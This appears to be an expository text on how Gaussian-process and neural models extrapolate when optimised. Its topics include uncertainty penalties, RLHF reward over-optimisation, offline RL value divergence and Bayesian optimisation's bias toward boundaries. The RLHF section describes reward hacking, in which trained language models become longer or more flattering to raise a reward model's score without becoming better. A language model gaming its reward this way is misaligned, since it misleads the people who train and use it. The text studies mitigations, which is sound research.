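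When researchers study people or learning within a prompt, they infer the kernel from the answers, so they need to test whether a kernel inferred on one occasion predicts the answers on another. Wilson and colleagues ran such a test by showing participants the same curve at the start and end of a series of six. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would make the same prediction both times, but the participants changed their continuations and became more confident and more accurate about the size of the variation. They had evidently learned about the kernel from the curves in between, as Lin and colleagues' method does when it estimates a prior from earlier datasets.

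## What happens when a system optimises an extrapolated prediction?

In most of the examples so far, the calendar, the edge of a survey or a user's question determined where the model had to predict. An optimiser instead chooses the input with the highest prediction, even if that input is far from the data. The way a kernel extrapolates therefore also determines which input the optimiser chooses.

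In the three-point example, the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 and a prior mean of zero gives a curve that peaks at 2.01 near x = 2.1 and then falls. An optimiser therefore picks a point near the best measurement, but only because the prior mean is low. With a prior mean of 5, the curve passes through the same points and then rises to 5, so the predictions at distant inputs are higher than any measured value. With a linear term, the prediction has no maximum. If x may range from 0 to 100, the optimiser picks 100, where the model predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 44.

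Optimisation also tends to pick candidates whose predictions are too high. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest prediction will be about 3.2 too high on average. Errors are usually larger away from the data, so the most overrated candidates tend to be there.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

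A common remedy is to subtract from each prediction a penalty that grows with its uncertainty, then maximise the result. The table shows this for the Gaussian-plus-linear kernel. The penalty is κ times the standard deviation in two columns and the variance divided by 2β in the last. Here β is a positive constant that the user sets, not the slope it denoted in the earlier section.

| x | Prediction | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | Variance/2β, β = 2 |
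|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 1.61 | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 4.02 | 1.60 | −0.82 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 6.43 | 2.74 | −0.94 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 3.49 | −1.05 | 2.87 |
| 20 | 16.07 | 7.15 | −1.78 | −3.84 |

Far from the data, the prediction rises by 0.803 per unit and its standard deviation by 0.443 (derived earlier), so the penalised score changes by 0.803 − 0.443κ per unit. The score keeps rising unless κ exceeds about 1.81. With κ = 2, it is highest at x = 2, the best measured point. With κ = 1, an optimiser that climbs in small steps from the data stops near x = 2.1, where the score is 2.01. The score then dips to about 1.35 near x = 4, but beyond x = 6.1 it exceeds 2.01 and keeps rising, so an optimiser that searches farther out never stops.

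Subtracting the variance always stops the optimiser at a finite x, because the variance grows with the square of x and the prediction only in proportion to x. For β of about 2 or more, the best input is near x = 0.803β/0.197, or about 4.1β. For β = 1, it is between 2.5 and 2.6. With β = 10, the optimiser stops at x = 41, which is 39 length-scales from the nearest measurement. The model predicts 33 there, with a standard deviation of 18.

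More data along the same line would send the optimiser farther out. With 21 measurements one unit apart, the slope's standard deviation is at most 0.054, and the optimiser stops at least 340β from the middle of the data. Going that far is reasonable if the function is a line plus a smooth deviation. If the function levels off at x = 25, the penalty gives no protection, because the model computes the variance assuming its kernel is right.

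With a Gaussian kernel alone, the standard deviation never exceeds 1, so the penalty levels off at κ or at 1/2β. This is harmless if the prediction also returns to a low constant. With a prior mean of 5, however, distant inputs score 5 − κ, and κ must exceed about 3 to keep the optimiser near the data. If someone fits a line and models only the residuals with a Gaussian kernel, the prediction rises without limit while the penalty stays bounded, so no choice of κ or β stops the score from rising.

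### Learned reward models

Developers of language models optimise a learned prediction when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the score is often a weighted sum of features that a transformer computes from the prompt and response, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, this is regression with a linear kernel on those features, fitted to comparisons instead of measured values. Such a score has no peak, and although normalisation layers inside the transformer can bound it, the highest score may still belong to a combination of features that no training example had.

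In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the result, known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the score from a stronger "gold" model, used in place of human judgement, levels off and then falls. The responses may become longer or more flattering without becoming better.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. If the penalty has weight β, the best distribution is the starting one multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Suppose the starting model draws x from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is 0.803x. Training then moves the mean to 1 + 0.803/β, which is about 9 when β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the model moves from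 its starting distribution, regardless of whether the reward model has any data where the trained model ends up.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty that does depend on the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose the reward of a response has mean μ and variance σ², and imagine an adversary who may lower the mean by δ at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. For Gaussians that cost is βδ²/2σ². The adversary wants to minimise μ − δ + βδ²/2σ², and the best choice is δ = σ²/β. What remains is

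μ − σ²/2β

which is the variance penalty from the last column of the table. They set the adversary's β equal to the KL weight for simplicity, so weakening the KL penalty automatically strengthens the uncertainty penalty. They say the two need not be equal.

The same paper also derives a score with the opposite sign. Averaging exp(r/β) over the uncertain reward r, as a standard Bayesian reading of the problem suggests, leads to the score μ + σ²/2β, which makes uncertain responses more attractive. In the three-point example, this score would grow with the square of x. The data don't show which sign is right, so the minus sign is a choice made to protect against overestimates.

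Hahami and colleagues also show that two earlier rules for combining several reward models are limits of the exact penalised reward. Averaging the scores is the limit of large β, and taking the lowest score is the limit of small β. The Gaussian formula can go wrong between these limits. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. With β = 0.1, the exact penalised reward is −0.84, but the Gaussian formula gives −2.96, lower than any of the ten scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty helps only if σ² tracks the real uncertainty.

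For a reward that is linear in its features, the uncertainty has an explicit formula. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses. The standard deviation of the advantage grows with the distance between the response's features and the group average, on a scale set by the training comparisons. If the estimated advantage is one standard deviation above zero, the true advantage has a 16% chance of being negative, in which case training would reinforce a response that it should discourage.

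### Staying where the reward model has data

Another approach measures distance from the training data directly. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were clear outliers in the model's compressed features. They were not clear outliers in the features of ordinary reward models, so the distance is informative only in suitable features. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the starting model's typical responses relative to their normal spread in each direction.

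The Mahalanobis distance grows in proportion to how far the features move, like the standard deviation of a linear model, so its penalty weight has a similar threshold. If the reward were linear in the features, the penalty would stop the optimiser from moving ever further away only if its weight exceeded the standard deviation of the reward among typical responses. Above that threshold, the best response would be the average one. Miao and colleagues compute the reward with a small network, so the real behaviour is less extreme.

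They tested the method with GPT-4 as the judge. On questions about helpfulness, Llama2-7B trained with the new reward model and the distance penalty won 66% of comparisons against a version trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 10%. Most of that gain came from the reward model. Against the same reward model without the distance penalty, the full method won 28% and lost 24%. The penalty helped more on questions about harmlessness, where the full method won 39% and lost 16%.

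Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested their view that over-optimisation is an extrapolation error. They fitted a language model to the reward model's training data and classed a response as unsupported if it contained a token that the language model predicted would not occur at that point in those data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because training had selected these responses for high scores and so favoured the reward model's mistakes.

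The method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves all other tokens' values unchanged. In the three-point example, this is like restricting x to the range from 0 to 2 and maximising the unpenalised prediction. A variance penalty also changes the ranking of inputs inside that range. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so any implementation needs a probability cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

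They trained Alpaca-7B against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With their method the gold score kept rising for all three sizes, while most of the five alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles, over-optimised. Ensembles failed partly because their members can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar response, and then they disagree little when they should disagree a lot. The gold model was a language model, so the experiment can't show how well the method follows human preferences, which vary more. The method also does little for unfamiliar prompts, which may have no supported response.

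### When the prediction is its own training target

In offline reinforcement learning, an extrapolation error can feed itself. The task is to learn good behaviour, for instance for a simulated robot, from a fixed set of recorded experience. A value network learns Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The record contains only the immediate reward r and the next state s′, so the training target is

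r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all possible actions a′ and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The maximum often falls on an action that the record doesn't contain. The network then learns from its own extrapolation, and no new measurement ever corrects it.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) uses the tangent kernel k to work out when the estimates grow without limit. Suppose x is a recorded input and x* is the input that supplies the maximum in its target. A training step that raises the value at x in proportion to k(x, x) also raises the target in proportion to γk(x*, x). If γk(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x), the target rises faster than the estimate, so the gap between them widens.

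A linear model Q = wx shows the effect. Let the recorded input be 1 and the maximising input 2, and suppose every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. With w = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate at x = 1 is 0.1 and its target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Raising w by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.01 but the target by 0.018, so the gap widens with every step and w grows forever. With a Gaussian kernel, this can't happen for a single recorded input, because k(x*, x) is never larger than k(x, x). It can still happen with many inputs, because a long length-scale also allows steep extrapolation.

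For a whole dataset, training diverges if the matrix γG(X*, X) − G(X, X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Here G(X, X) contains the kernel between all pairs of recorded inputs, and G(X*, X) contains the kernel between the maximising inputs and the recorded ones. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation, and in their experiments with different discount factors, a positive eigenvalue accompanied divergence. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts that one divided by the size of the error falls linearly with training steps. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and correctly predicted a collapse at step 605. The theory assumes that the kernel and the chosen actions have settled, which they observed but could not explain. It also leaves out two common ways to stabilise training, which are keeping actions close to the recorded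 ones and computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the network.

The cause is that ReLU networks grow linearly outside their data. In a simple example, changing the output at the input (0.1, 0.2) changed it about 4.5 times as much at the distant input (4, 4). Layer normalisation, which bounds a wide network's predictions, made the effect largest near the original input and smaller with distance. When two algorithms were trained on 1% of the usual data for nine simulated robot tasks, it also raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. With all the data, it made little difference. *WOMBET* (2026), which transfers experience from one environment to another, still relies on this bound, combined with the lowest estimate from several value networks.

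A bounded prediction can still have its maximum in the wrong place. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded actions with those that maximise the learned value. In data from a hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible. Layer normalisation stopped the learned values from exploding, but the maximising actions were still near the limit, with a size of 0.94 compared with 0.95 without normalisation.

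The paper's method lowers the values outside the data. It trains the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, which acts roughly like a low prior mean in a Gaussian process. It also multiplies all rewards by a large constant. Combined with layer normalisation, this makes the network treat inputs inside and outside the data as less similar, so raising values inside has less effect outside. On two datasets from the largest maze in a standard benchmark, the method scored 66 and 51, while the best scores among ten earlier methods were 22 and 14.

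### Searching the edges on purpose

Bayesian optimisation often adds the uncertainty to the prediction instead of subtracting it, because it can measure the function at each input it chooses. If a distant input turns out to be poor, the new measurement corrects the model, and the search wastes only one evaluation. Adding the uncertainty is therefore reasonable, but it draws the search towards the edges of the permitted region.

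In the three-point example, x = 1.5 and x = 2.5 are both half a unit from the nearest measurement. With the Gaussian kernel alone, the standard deviation is 0.13 at x = 1.5, which has measurements on both sides, and 0.36 at x = 2.5, which has them on only one. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) attributes the search's bias toward the boundary to this one-sidedness. The effect grows with the number of input variables. Only an eighth of a small ball centred on the corner of a cube lies inside the cube, and in ten dimensions the fraction is about a thousandth. Since the variance doesn't depend on the measured values, the search is biased toward corners before any measurements are made. With the plain linear kernel that Doumont and colleagues tested, the search always selects a point on the boundary.

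In a test with three inputs, Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, counted where the first five evaluations after the initial ones fell. The corners made up 2.5% of the region and received 60% of the evaluations, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%. The standard search reached the test function's lowest point in 83% of runs when they placed it in a corner and in 19% when they placed it in the interior. They then multiplied the uncertainty by a weight that depends only on position, leaving the predictions unchanged. Searches using three versions of this weighting reached the lowest point in 50% to 69% of runs when it was in the interior, but in only 17% to 33% when it was in a corner.

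Other remedies change the model or the starting points. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) adds artificial observations that the function gets worse towards the edges, which helps if the best point is inside. A mirror-image kernel, which treats the function as reflected at the boundary, removed only 7% of the excess preference for the edges with two inputs and 28% with six. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) recommends starting with some randomly placed evaluations. When the length-scale is short, an evaluation at a corner reduces the uncertainty only around that corner, and a region with 20 inputs has more than a million corners.
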